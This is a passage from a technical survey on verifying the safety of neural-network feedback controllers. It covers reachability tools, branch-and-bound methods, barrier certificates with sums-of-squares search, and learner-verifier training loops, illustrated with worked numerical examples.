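The command then lies within −0.5x ± 0.25r, so x⁺ lies within 0.5x ± 0.25r. The new set is [−0.75r, 0.75r], which is larger than the true reachable set but smaller than the previous set. The result depends on the choice of slope, as the table shows for the starting set [−1, 1].

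| Bounds on the network | Half-width after one step | Half-width after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.5 | 57.7 |
| Linear, lower slope 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear, lower slope 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Linear, lower slope 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| True set | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Slope 1 gives the exact set here only because the example is simple. Splitting the states at x = 0 would also give the exact set, since each ReLU unit is linear on either side. In a large network, neither method removes all of the error with a practical amount of computation.

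### Ways of joining network and plant

Tools differ mainly in how they preserve this correlation. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) distinguishes tools that describe the network and the plant in one mathematical form from tools that analyse them separately and combine the results. A shared form makes it easier to keep the correlation, while separate analysis makes it possible to choose a suitable method for each part.

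Verisig turns the network into a hybrid system. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth activation that rises from 0 to 1. For a fixed z, the equation

dg/dt = z·g(1 − g), with g(0) = ½,

has the solution g(t) = σ(tz), so g equals σ(z) at t = 1. Each layer becomes a mode that lasts one unit of artificial time, during which the plant's variables stand still. A reachability tool can then process the network with the methods it uses for the plant. The translation itself introduces no error, but it adds at least one nonlinear variable for each unit in a layer, and reachability tools struggle with large nonlinear systems. It also doesn't apply to ReLU, which is not smooth.

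Sherlock and ReachNN replace the network with a polynomial and an interval that bounds the error. Sherlock fits its polynomial by regression on samples of the network's inputs and outputs, while ReachNN uses a Bernstein polynomial, which it computes directly from the network's values on a grid. For max(0, x) on [−1, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 uses the values at −1, 0 and 1 and is (x + 1)²/4. It is never below the true value and exceeds it by at most 0.25. A well-fitted quadratic, 0.5x² + 0.5x + 1/16, is within 1/16 of the true value over the whole interval.

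The tool then has a polynomial for the command, which fits easily into a Taylor model of the plant. It must prove the error bound, because a polynomial that matches the network at the samples can be wrong between them. It also needs a new polynomial at each reading, since the set of states has changed. The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. A grid with three points per input has 729 points for six inputs and 531,441 for twelve.

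NNV uses star sets, each consisting of all points c + a₁v₁ + … + a_pv_p whose coefficients satisfy a list of linear inequalities. At a ReLU unit that can be on or off, NNV can split the star in two, leaving the unit's value unchanged in one part and setting it to zero in the other. This is exact, and state and command stay correlated because they depend on the same coefficients, but k such units can produce up to 2^k stars. NNV can instead keep one star and enclose the unit's graph in a triangle, which adds a coefficient and some over-approximation.

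CORA describes both parts with polynomial zonotopes, in which the coefficients may multiply one another. The set of points (a, a²) for a between −1 and 1, for instance, is a piece of a parabola. CORA replaces each activation with a polynomial and adds a generator for the error. In the example above, let x = ra and use the fitted quadratic for both ReLU terms:

ReLU(x) ∈ r(0.5a² + 0.5a + 1/16 ± 1/16)

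ReLU(−x) ∈ r(0.5a² − 0.5a + 1/16 ± 1/16).

The squared terms cancel in u because both contain the same a, so u lies within r/16 of −0.5ra. The next set has half-width 0.5625r, compared with 0.75r for linear bounds of slope 0.5.

CROWN-Reach uses different methods for the network and the plant. It applies the linear bounds of the CROWN family to the network and Taylor models from Flow* to the plant, then combines them symbolically. In the example, the command within −0.5x ± 0.25r gives the state at time t after the reading:

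x(t) ∈ (1 − 0.5t)x ± 0.25rt, for t from 0 to 1.

This is a Taylor model whose variables are the state at the reading and the time elapsed since then, so it also covers the states between readings. The tool splits the set of initial states when the result is too coarse. It can run the network analysis on a GPU but computes the Taylor models on CPUs.

CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax all took part in the 2026 competition for neural controllers. JuliaReach passes zonotopes through the network and Taylor models through the plant. immrax tracks the limits of a box or other polytope that encloses the reachable set, and uses CROWN for the network. Sasaki and colleagues note that immrax supports only continuous feedback, so it analyses each benchmark without the sample-and-hold. Its proofs therefore apply to a different closed loop, and the benchmark itself may be unsafe even if the continuous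 version is safe.

### Branch-and-bound across time steps

Another family of tools turns the whole verification problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU unit with output y and input z between l and u, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uq, y ≤ z − l(1 − q), with q equal to 0 or 1.

Setting q = 1 forces y = z, and q = 0 forces y = 0, so the encoding is exact. OVERTVerify and OvertPoly use piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds for the plant, so one solver can analyze the network and plant together over several steps. The difficulty is that this can require many integer variables. Unicycle, an ARCH-COMP benchmark that models a simplified car, can need up to 25,000, because its network has 500 hidden units and its horizon is 50 readings. Both tools also require ReLU activations.

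CLIPPER, the algorithm introduced in *Closing the Loop*, keeps the combined view of network and plant but replaces the integer program with bound propagation. It lays out all the steps up to the horizon as one large function of the initial state and the disturbances. Then it bounds the plant's nonlinear terms with linear functions, much as CROWN does for activations. For the coasting boat, with speed v between 0.9 and 1.1, the drag term satisfies

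2v − 1 ≤ v² ≤ 2v − 0.99.

Bounds like these can be propagated through both the plant and the network. CLIPPER first computes a box around the reachable states at each step. This takes little computation, but the boxes lose the dependencies between variables and are subject to the wrapping effect. If the boxes fail to prove the requirement, CLIPPER computes linear bounds in terms of the initial state, which preserve dependencies across steps.

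If these bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem by fixing a ReLU unit as on or off, or by dividing the range of a state variable at any time step. It chooses the split that it estimates will tighten the final bound the most. With the same number of subproblems, splitting at intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller on two benchmarks than splitting only the initial set, but took 25% longer on one benchmark and 15% longer on the other.

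Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the twelve problem instances from the 2025 competition. The table shows seven of them, with times in seconds.

| Instance | State variables | Readings | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12 |
| Unicycle car | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 |
| Aircraft attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | no result | not supported |
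| Navigation, first instance | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | not supported |
| Navigation, second instance | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | not supported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no result | no result | not supported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no result | no result | not supported |

CLIPPER solved ten of the twelve instances and CORA eight. CLIPPER proved the requirement in six of its ten. The requirement is false in the other four, and to solve those it only had to compute the reachable sets. CLIPPER was between 3.5 and 1,000 times faster than the integer-programming tools on the instances they support, but CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the car and navigation problems, probably because CORA's zonotopes can rotate with the set while CLIPPER reports boxes.

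These results hold for discrete-time plants. The developers replaced each differential equation with the Euler step x(k + 1) = x(k) + f(x(k))Δt, which can behave differently from the original. The frictionless spring oscillates with constant amplitude, but under Euler steps of 0.1 time units its amplitude grows by 28% in 50 steps. A proof about the discrete model therefore doesn't apply to the continuous plant without a bound on this difference. CROWN-Reach normally works in continuous time and was modified for the comparison, so its four solved instances are a poor guide to its usual performance.

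The initial sets in these problems are also small. In the original car benchmark, the two position coordinates each start within a range of 0.05, and the heading and speed each start within a range of 0.01. Covering a unit square of starting positions, with ranges of 0.1 for heading and speed, would take 40,000 such sets. CORA takes 13.3 seconds per set, so the whole computation would take about six days on one machine.

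### Forward and backward analysis combined

The tools above compute reachable sets forwards from the initial states. Over a long horizon, the over-approximation may grow too large in the last few steps, or those steps may take most of the computation time. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) replaces these steps with backward analysis from the unsafe states or the goal.

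With disturbances, the backward set needed depends on the property being proved. To prove that the system avoids U, the set must include every state from which some disturbance could lead into U, so an over-approximation is safe to use. To prove that the system reaches a goal G, the set must include only states from which every disturbance leads into G, which calls for an under-approximation. FABRIC computes forward sets for most of the horizon and backward sets for the rest. The system avoids U if the forward sets stay clear of U and the last one is disjoint from the backward sets of U. It reaches G if the last forward set lies inside the backward set of G.

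At the start of a backward analysis, little is known about where the relevant states are, so the first bounds are loose. FABRIC tightens them by repeating the analysis on the smaller range left by the previous round. The example network can illustrate this with linear bounds in place of FABRIC's integer programs. Suppose the unsafe set is 1 to 1.2 and the operating range is −10 to 10. The states that reach the unsafe set in one step are those from 2 to 2.4. On the full range, x⁺ lies within 0.5x ± 2.5, which leaves −3 to 7.4. On that smaller range, the same method (with parallel upper and lower lines) has an error of only 1.07 and leaves −0.13 to 4.53. A third round leaves 1.87 to 2.53. All the remaining states are positive, so both ReLU units are linear there and the fourth round gives exactly 2 to 2.4.

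On an aircraft attitude problem with six variables, this refinement took less time than the earlier tool HyBReach-MILP and produced a backward set more than 2,900 times smaller. But HyBReach-MILP often reached its time limit, and the comparison uses the loose bounds it had when it stopped.

For the combined method, the developers trained ReLU networks of three sizes for each of three plants. The times in seconds for the largest networks were:

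| Plant | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding U |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle car | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Aircraft attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

The forward analysis establishes both properties in one run, so FABRIC's two times should be added before comparing them. FABRIC is then about 3.7 times faster for the car, but takes twice as long for the aircraft and nearly eight times as long for the cart. The comparison used OvertPoly's forward method, which is slow on the car benchmark. CORA and CLIPPER solved the competition's version of the car in 13 and 79 seconds respectively, though with a different network and on different hardware. Backward analysis looks most useful where a method is already precise but slow, and the tests don't show whether it would help the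 faster tools.

### Networks with memory

The networks so far respond only to the current state. A recurrent neural network also keeps a hidden state h from one reading to the next:

h_t = σ(W_h·h_(t−1) + W_x·x_t + b).

The same x can therefore produce different commands at different times. Copying the network once per time step gives a single feedforward network whose size grows with the horizon.

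Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid building this large network by using hybrid zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope whose coefficients must satisfy linear equations, with some coefficients limited to −1 or 1. Such a two-valued coefficient can represent whether a ReLU unit is on or off, so one hybrid zonotope can describe a set made of many separate pieces. The method stores pairs of initial and later states. Fixing the initial states gives the forward reachable set, and fixing the later states gives the backward one. Both sets are exact for ReLU networks.

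Each undecided unit adds one two-valued coefficient, four ordinary generators and three equations. To limit this growth, the user sets how many units to treat exactly, and the method replaces the graph of each remaining unit with a triangle. For a unit with inputs between l and u, the triangle has area −lu/2. The method treats the units with the largest triangles exactly. For example, a unit with inputs from −1 to 1 (area 0.5) takes priority over one with inputs from −0.1 to 1 (area 0.05).

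Zhang and Xu applied the method to two connected carts, using a recurrent network of 4 units to model the plant and another of 8 units as the controller. By the fifth step, nine units were undecided. Zhang and Xu give no running times and no comparison with other tools, so it is unclear how far the method scales. The result is also exact only for the network that models the carts. It is not a proof about the original equations, because the method does not bound the difference between them and the network.

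### Better polynomials for smooth networks

Taylor polynomials match a function closely near one point but can fail badly over a wide range. The Taylor series of tanh around 0 begins z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15. At z = 2 the true value is 0.96, but stopping at degree 5 gives 3.6 and at degree 7 gives −3.3. More terms make the error worse, because the series converges only for |z| below π/2, about 1.57. The limit is π/2 because tanh becomes infinite at the complex points ±iπ/2. A sharper activation, such as tanh(5z), has a proportionally smaller range of convergence.

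Chebyshev polynomials spread the error across the whole interval. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) replaced Taylor polynomials with them and left the rest of the analysis unchanged. They prove that for functions with this kind of singularity, a Taylor bound of any degree works only on intervals up to a limited width, while a Chebyshev bound works on an interval of any width if the degree is high enough. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1] at degree 10, the Taylor enclosure was 30 million times as wide as the true range, and the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide.

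The gains in closed loops were much smaller. Xie and Alanwar measured the widest initial set for which each method could complete a proof at degree 4. With sigmoid and tanh controllers for the TORA cart, Chebyshev polynomials allowed sets 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide as Taylor polynomials did. With a tanh controller for adaptive cruise control, the sets were 1.05 times as wide. The limit came mostly from parts of the analysis that both methods share. Switching to Chebyshev polynomials turned an inconclusive result into a proof in two further systems, but neither had a neural network controller. The switch made no difference for a closed loop with a ReLU controller, because ReLU has a corner at zero, where smooth polynomials of either kind fit poorly.

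## Barrier certificates: proving safety with one function

To prove safety with a barrier certificate, the verifier looks for a single function of the state and checks that it satisfies a few inequalities. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced the method. A flowpipe follows the system through time, so its errors can build up and its proof usually stops at the horizon. A barrier certificate avoids both problems because its proof computes no trajectories.

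### The conditions and their proof

Let the plant obey dx/dt = f(x, w), with the disturbance w in W, and let X be the region of states under study. A barrier certificate is a differentiable function B with

B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀,

B(x) > 0 for every x in U,

∇B(x)·f(x, w) ≤ 0 for every x in X and every w in W.

The expression ∇B·f, written B′ from here on, is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. It can be computed from B and f, the right-hand side of the differential equation, without solving the equation.

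The proof of safety is short. Suppose a trajectory starts in X₀, stays in X and is in U at some time T. Then

B(x(T)) = B(x(0)) + ∫₀ᵀ B′ dt ≤ B(x(0)) ≤ 0,

because B′ is never positive. But B is positive everywhere in U, so no such trajectory exists. T can be any time, so the system is safe for ever.

Take a mass on a spring with friction, where x₁ is the position and x₂ the velocity:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂.

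The mass starts within 0.5 of the origin, and the unsafe states are those with x₁ ≥ 1.2. Let B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. B is at most −0.75 on the starting states and at least 0.44 on the unsafe states. Its rate of change is 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂(−x₁ − x₂) = −2x₂², which is never positive. B therefore stays negative, so the mass never reaches x₁ = 1.2. B is twice the energy minus a constant, and it never increases because friction only removes energy.

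Prajna and Jadbabaie's first example is a spring that weakens as it stretches, with dx₂/dt = −x₁ + (p/3)x₁³ − x₂ and an unknown constant p between 0.9 and 1.1. They found a certificate of degree 4. The starting set contains an unstable equilibrium, and a trajectory that starts close enough to it can stay near it for any length of time before moving away. They note that forward reachable sets over a finite horizon therefore cannot verify the system's safety exactly.

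### Jumps

A hybrid system needs one function B_m for each mode m, and each function has to meet the three conditions only where its mode's invariant holds. Each jump from a mode m to a mode n adds another condition. If the guard holds at x and B_m(x) ≤ 0, then B_n(x⁺) ≤ 0 must hold for every state x⁺ that the reset allows. Together, these conditions ensure that neither a flow nor a jump can make the current mode's function positive.

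The method can also handle constraints on a whole signal, which reachability tools of the time could not. In one of Prajna and Jadbabaie's examples, the unknown part is a controller whose output never has more total energy than its input. They asked whether any such controller could steer a three-variable system with a relay from one small ball of states to another while keeping the state within distance 4 of the origin. A certificate of degree 4 proved that none could. A related function can bound the probability of reaching U when the disturbance is random, as *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* explains.

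### Conditions on the boundary alone

Requiring B′ ≤ 0 everywhere is often too strict. If a small force w between −0.1 and 0.1 acts on the mass, then dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂ + w. For the function above, B′ becomes −2x₂² + 2x₂w, which is positive at x₂ = 0.05 and w = 0.1.

No other polynomial works either. The force can push the mass from rest to any nearby state and back again, so if B never rises along a trajectory, it must have the same value at all these states. A polynomial that is constant on a region is constant everywhere, and a constant cannot be positive on U and negative or zero on X₀.

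The system is safe all the same, and B = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² − 1 shows why. It is at most −0.625 on the starting states and at least 0.08 on the unsafe ones. Its rate of change is

B′ = −(B + 1) + w(x₁ + 2x₂).

On the ellipse B = 0, the sum x₁ + 2x₂ is at most 2 in absolute value, so B′ is at most −0.8. B can rise near the origin, but this does not affect safety, because a trajectory has to cross the ellipse to reach U.

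Prajna and Jadbabaie's main theorem therefore requires B′ ≤ 0 only where B = 0. As printed, this condition is slightly too weak. Let dx/dt = 1, with the system starting at −1 and the unsafe state at 1, and take B = x³. Then B′ = 3x², which is zero at the only point where B = 0, so all the conditions hold. Yet the state reaches 1 after two time units. The condition doesn't rule this out because B can change from negative to positive at a point where its derivative is zero.

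A strict inequality, B′ < 0 wherever B = 0, prevents B from rising to zero from below, because B′ could not be negative at the moment B reached zero. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) defines certificates this way. The weak inequality is also enough if f is smooth and the gradient of B is nonzero wherever B = 0.

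The flaw does not affect the certificates that Prajna and Jadbabaie computed. Their program searches for a polynomial α with B′ ≤ αB throughout X. Under this inequality, the product of B and exp(−∫α dt) never increases along a trajectory, so B cannot become positive if it starts at or below zero. For B = x³ no polynomial α works, because α would have to grow without limit near x = 0.

### Exponential and Darboux-type conditions

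*Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) replaces α with a constant λ that the user chooses:

B′ ≤ λB.

With λ = 0 this is the original condition. A negative λ lets B rise where it is negative, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and requires B to fall where it is positive. For the mass with the extra force, any λ between −0.98 and −0.02 works over the whole plane. A positive λ is stricter than zero on the safe side, since B must keep falling there.

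With λ fixed, the average of two certificates is also a certificate. This convexity allows efficient optimisation. The boundary-only condition lacks this property because the boundary moves when B changes. *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares* (2018) compares the original condition with one that restricts B less inside the safe set, and certifies a much larger region with the less restrictive condition. Control barrier functions use a similar inequality to choose commands.

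The right-hand side can also be a nonlinear function ω(B). *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems* (Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2018) explains all these versions with one argument. If b solves the one-variable equation db/dt = ω(b) and starts at the same value as B, then b stays at or above B. So if b never becomes positive, neither does B.

Darboux polynomials, which date from 1878, are polynomials p that satisfy p′ = αp for some polynomial α. Suppose a population of prey x changes at the rate x(2 − y), where y is the number of predators. Then p = x is a Darboux polynomial with α = 2 − y, and x(t) equals x(0) times an exponential. So x never changes sign, however y varies, and trajectories cannot cross the surface p = 0 from either side.

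Such polynomials are hard to find. *Pegasus* (Sogokon, Mitsch and colleagues, 2020) describes a program of the same name that searches for invariant sets for the theorem prover KeYmaera X. If α is zero, p is a conserved quantity, and its coefficients solve a set of linear equations. Otherwise the unknown coefficients of p multiply those of α, and the equations become nonlinear. Whether an arbitrary polynomial system has a Darboux polynomial is an open problem.

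### k-induction

In discrete time, where x⁺ = f(x), the usual condition is that B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(x⁺) ≤ 0. This is proof by induction, one step at a time. A weaker condition requires B ≤ 0 at the next state only if B ≤ 0 at the previous k states, but the verifier must then check directly that B ≤ 0 at the first k states of every trajectory.

For example, the system x₁⁺ = 2x₂, x₂⁺ = x₁/4 starts with |x₁| ≤ 0.5 and |x₂| ≤ 0.4, and its unsafe states are those with |x₁| ≥ 1.2. The function B = x₁² − 1 fails ordinary induction because the state x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, where B is negative, leads to x₁ = 2, where B is positive. But x₁ halves every two steps, so if |x₁| ≤ 1 at two consecutive states, then |x₁| ≤ 0.5 at the next. The first two values of |x₁| are at most 0.5 and 0.8, so k-induction with k = 2 proves safety using a function of x₁ alone.

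The simpler function makes the condition harder to check, because the condition now involves f applied k times. If f is a polynomial of degree 3, applying it three times gives a polynomial of degree 27. Continuous time has no discrete steps, so the verifier has to choose a sampling interval and also bound what happens between samples.

### Lyapunov functions

The main idea of barrier certificates comes from the Lyapunov function, the standard tool for proving that a system is stable. A Lyapunov function V is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and V′ ≤ 0 along trajectories, so trajectories that start close to the equilibrium stay close. If V′ < 0 away from the equilibrium, nearby trajectories also converge to it. For the spring without the extra force, V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² satisfies V′ = −V, so V decays as e^(−t) and the mass comes to rest.

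Subtracting a constant c from a Lyapunov function V gives a barrier certificate, provided that V ≤ c on X₀ and V > c on U. But a barrier certificate does not have to come from a Lyapunov function. It needs no equilibrium or lowest point, and it can prove that a system that never settles is safe. In the weakening spring example, the starting set contains a second equilibrium, where every function has a rate of change of zero, so no function can decrease strictly over all the starting states.

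### Searching with sums of squares

To find B automatically, one fixes a template, such as all polynomials of degree 4 in the state variables, and has a computer choose the coefficients. Each condition then requires some polynomial to be nonnegative on some set. Deciding this is NP-hard in general, so the tools check whether the polynomial is a sum of squares, which is a stronger condition but easier to test.

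For the spring without the extra force, three identities prove all three conditions:

−B − (0.25 − x₁² − x₂²) = 0.75

B − 0.44 − 2.4(x₁ − 1.2) = (x₁ − 1.2)² + x₂²

−B′ = 2x₂².

The bracket 0.25 − x₁² − x₂² is nonnegative exactly on the starting states, so −B is at least 0.75 there. The term x₁ − 1.2 is nonnegative exactly on the unsafe states, so B is at least 0.44 there. The factor 2.4 is called a multiplier. In larger problems, the multipliers are sums of squares with unknown coefficients.

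A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when p = ZᵀQZ, where Z is a list of monomials (products of powers of the variables) and Q is a symmetric matrix with vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every real vector v. Matching coefficients on both sides gives linear equations in the unknowns, and finding such a Q that satisfies them is a semidefinite program, which solvers handle efficiently at moderate sizes.

This works only if the unknowns do not multiply each other. In the condition B′ ≤ αB, the unknowns α and B do, so Prajna and Jadbabaie fix one while searching for the other, then swap. In their second example, a system with three variables and a controller that switches on and off must never let |x₁| exceed 5. With α fixed at zero, the first B they found covered disturbances of up to 0.005. Fixing that B and searching for α raised the limit to 0.625, and fixing the new α and searching for B again raised it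 to the required 1. Such a procedure can get stuck below the best possible value.

The matrix Q grows quickly. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has up to (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients. If f has degree 3 and B has degree 4, then B′ has degree 6, and Z contains all monomials up to degree 3. The table gives the sizes for the condition on B′ alone.

| State variables | Degree of B | Coefficients of B | Rows of Q | Distinct entries of Q |
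|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 10 | 55 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,001 | 286 | 41,041 |
| 20 | 4 | 10,626 | 1,771 | 1,569,106 |
| 10 | 8 | 43,758 | 3,003 | 4,510,506 |

For a fixed degree, the number of entries grows polynomially with the number of variables, far more slowly than the exponential growth of a Hamilton-Jacobi grid. But here the growth approaches the sixth power, so doubling the variables can multiply the entries by up to 64.

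### Numerical error

Semidefinite solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so their answers satisfy the equations only approximately, and a tiny error can invalidate a certificate. Suppose the solver returns B = x₁² + 1.0000001x₂² − 1 for the spring. Then B′ contains the extra term −0.0000002x₁x₂, which makes it positive at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −0.00000005. The function x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² − 1 remains a valid certificate under errors of this size because its B′ is clearly negative everywhere except at the origin.

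One remedy is to round the coefficients to fractions and check the result exactly. *Exact safety verification of hybrid systems using sums-of-squares representation* refines the numerical answer, then recovers fractions that satisfy the conditions exactly. Pegasus also rounds to fractions. KeYmaera X then proves every proposed invariant set again from its own axioms, so a mistake in the search can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

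Checking a barrier certificate is much easier than finding one. If the system's equations are polynomial and a set is defined by polynomial inequalities, an algorithm can always decide whether trajectories can leave the set. In principle, one could find certificates the same way by treating every coefficient of the template as an unknown. But the running time of the practical algorithms is doubly exponential in the number of unknowns, and a degree-4 template in ten variables has 1,001 coefficients.

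### What a failed search shows

If the solver finds no certificate, the system may still be safe. The template may have too low a degree, or the user may have chosen the wrong λ. Some polynomials are also nonnegative without being sums of squares, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) gives an example of a valid certificate that does not satisfy the stronger conditions the solver uses. A failed search also yields no trajectory into U, so it does little to help the engineer find a fault.

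Every safe system on a finite graph has a certificate. Suppose node 1 is the start, node 4 is unsafe, and arrows run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. B must not rise along an arrow, so the path through node 2 forces B(4) ≤ B(1) ≤ 0, and no certificate exists. If the last arrow ran from 4 to 2 instead, node 4 would be unreachable, and B could be 0 at the first three nodes and 1 at node 4. *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) extends this reasoning to differential equations by showing that if no certificate exists, material could flow steadily from X₀ to U, which requires a trajectory between them.

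Their theorem assumes that the sets are closed and bounded and that some function strictly decreases along trajectories everywhere in X. The second assumption rules out equilibria and closed orbits in X, since no function can keep decreasing along a trajectory that stands still or returns to its start. One can sometimes remove a small region around an equilibrium from X, but only if the region contains no initial or unsafe states and trajectories cross its boundary in only one direction.

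Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, replaces this assumption with robustness. A system is robustly safe if it stays safe even when its velocity deviates from f by some small amount ε at every moment. Ratschan proves that every robustly safe differential equation has a certificate with B′ < 0 on the boundary, as long as the set of safe states is bounded and X₀ and U do not touch. To construct the certificate, Ratschan takes the set of states that the perturbed system can reach and measures how long an unperturbed trajectory needs to get to its edge. Robustness ensures that a trajectory crosses the edge at most once, so this time is well defined, and smoothing it gives the certificate. The spring with friction meets these conditions if every state at distance 1.2 or more from the origin counts as unsafe.

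Without friction the spring is safe but not robustly safe, because tiny pushes in rhythm with the motion would eventually carry it to 1.2. It has no certificate with B′ < 0 on the boundary. Every trajectory is a circle, so if B falls through zero at one point of the circle, it has to rise through zero at another. The function B = x₁² + x₂² − 1 does satisfy the weaker condition B′ ≤ 0, so whether a certificate exists can depend on the definition used. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) reviews earlier existence results and reports finding none that gave necessary and sufficient conditions without restricting the class of systems.

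These theorems guarantee that a smooth function exists, but it need not be a polynomial of a degree any solver can handle, so they do not make the search easier.

### Compared with flowpipes

Once found, a certificate is a better proof than a flowpipe in several ways. It covers unlimited time, and its length does not depend on a time horizon. Another program can check it without repeating the search, whereas anyone checking a flowpipe usually has to trust or repeat thousands of set operations. Over-approximation cannot build up because the proof has no successive steps. PRoTECT's unlimited-time proof for the enzyme model was a certificate of this type.

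The drawback of a barrier certificate is that a person or a program has to guess the function. A flowpipe tool can always compute the next step, and even a loose result shows roughly where the system goes. If the states of interest change, the tool can run again. A certificate search is one large problem, and if it fails, it returns almost nothing. Its success depends on the template and condition, which the user often chooses by trial and error. Flowpipes are usually more practical for a short manoeuvre of a plant with many variables, and certificates for a small polynomial system that runs indefinitely.

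A neural controller takes away much of this advantage. With the command u = κ(x), the condition on B′ involves the network, which is not a polynomial. A ReLU network usually has far too many linear pieces to write a separate sum-of-squares condition for each. Sample-and-hold adds the held command and a clock to the state. The polynomial template also becomes a limitation, since the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour may be as irregular as the controller. Kranzlmüller and colleagues, among others, use a neural network for B as well, which removes the template but requires a different way of checking the three conditions.

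## Learning the certificate along with the controller

Some researchers argue that engineers should train the certificate along with the controller instead of searching for one after training. They fit two neural networks together, the controller κ and a certificate B, which is a barrier or Lyapunov function. If a condition on B fails somewhere, training can change B, κ or both. A search that starts from a finished controller can change only B, so it cannot succeed if the controller is unsafe.

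Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, apply this to teams of robots and platoons of vehicles. They first obtain a controller by reinforcement learning or by imitating a conventional controller. They then train it further, together with a Lyapunov function for reaching the goal and a barrier function for avoiding collisions. They try to satisfy the conditions on both functions while changing the controller's commands as little as possible.

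### The loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a barrier certificate, the loss has one penalty term for each condition:

L = Σ max(0, B(x)) over samples x from X₀

 + Σ max(0, ε − B(x)) over samples x from U

 + Σ max(0, B′(x) − λB(x)) over samples x from X.

Each penalty is zero if its condition holds at the sample and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. The small positive constant ε gives the strict inequality B > 0 a margin. The third term uses the exponential condition B′ ≤ λB because random samples almost never fall exactly on the boundary B = 0. The controller enters the loss through B′ = ∇B·f(x, κ(x)), so each training step can adjust the weights of both networks.

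Getting the loss to zero is difficult. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) call the training "inherently challenging and somewhat heuristic". They first train B only to separate safe from unsafe states, then gradually add the condition on B′. They also give extra weight to the unsafe samples that B misclassifies most badly.

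Zero loss on samples proves nothing about the states in between. Take the loop from the earlier example, where x⁺ = x + u and u = −0.5x. The system starts between −1 and 1, the unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 2, and B = |x| − 1.5. In discrete time, the third term penalises samples where B(x) ≤ 0 but B(x⁺) > 0. Let the samples be the multiples of 0.1, and add three ReLU units to the controller:

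100·ReLU(x − 0.52) − 200·ReLU(x − 0.55) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.58).

This sum is zero except between 0.52 and 0.58, where it rises to a peak of 3. No sample lies in that range, so the loss is still zero. But the system can start at 0.55, and from there it jumps to 3.275, which is unsafe.

Denser samples would reveal this spike, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for the points of a Hamilton-Jacobi grid. Samples can support a proof if one also knows a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the functions change between samples, but steep functions then need very dense samples.

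### The learner-verifier loop

The usual solution, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, alternates between training and checking. A learner trains B and κ on a finite set of samples until the loss is zero. A verifier then searches the whole state space for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to the samples and resumes training. If it proves that none exists, B is a valid certificate.

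In the example, the verifier might return x = 0.55, and further training would flatten the spike or move it elsewhere. The loop may never end, because correcting one violation can create another. A counterexample shows that the candidate B is invalid, but not that the system is unsafe, since the violation may occur at a state that no trajectory reaches.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) introduced this approach for neural controllers. Its learner trained a controller and a Lyapunov network together, and the SMT solver dReal checked the result. *Fossil 2.0* (2024) describes a general tool for producing certificates this way. In tests by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, FOSSIL needed about one cycle of training and checking on each of five non-polynomial systems, but an average of 17 on a linear system with eight variables. Each cycle can include up to 1,000 training passes.

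### Three kinds of checker

An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers can be satisfied. To check the condition on the boundary, the user asks the solver whether any state x violates it, with B(x) = 0 and B′(x) ≥ 0. If none does, the condition holds. Solvers such as Z3 can decide this exactly when B and f are polynomials, but not for tanh networks or for plants with sines and exponentials, so researchers usually use dReal for those.

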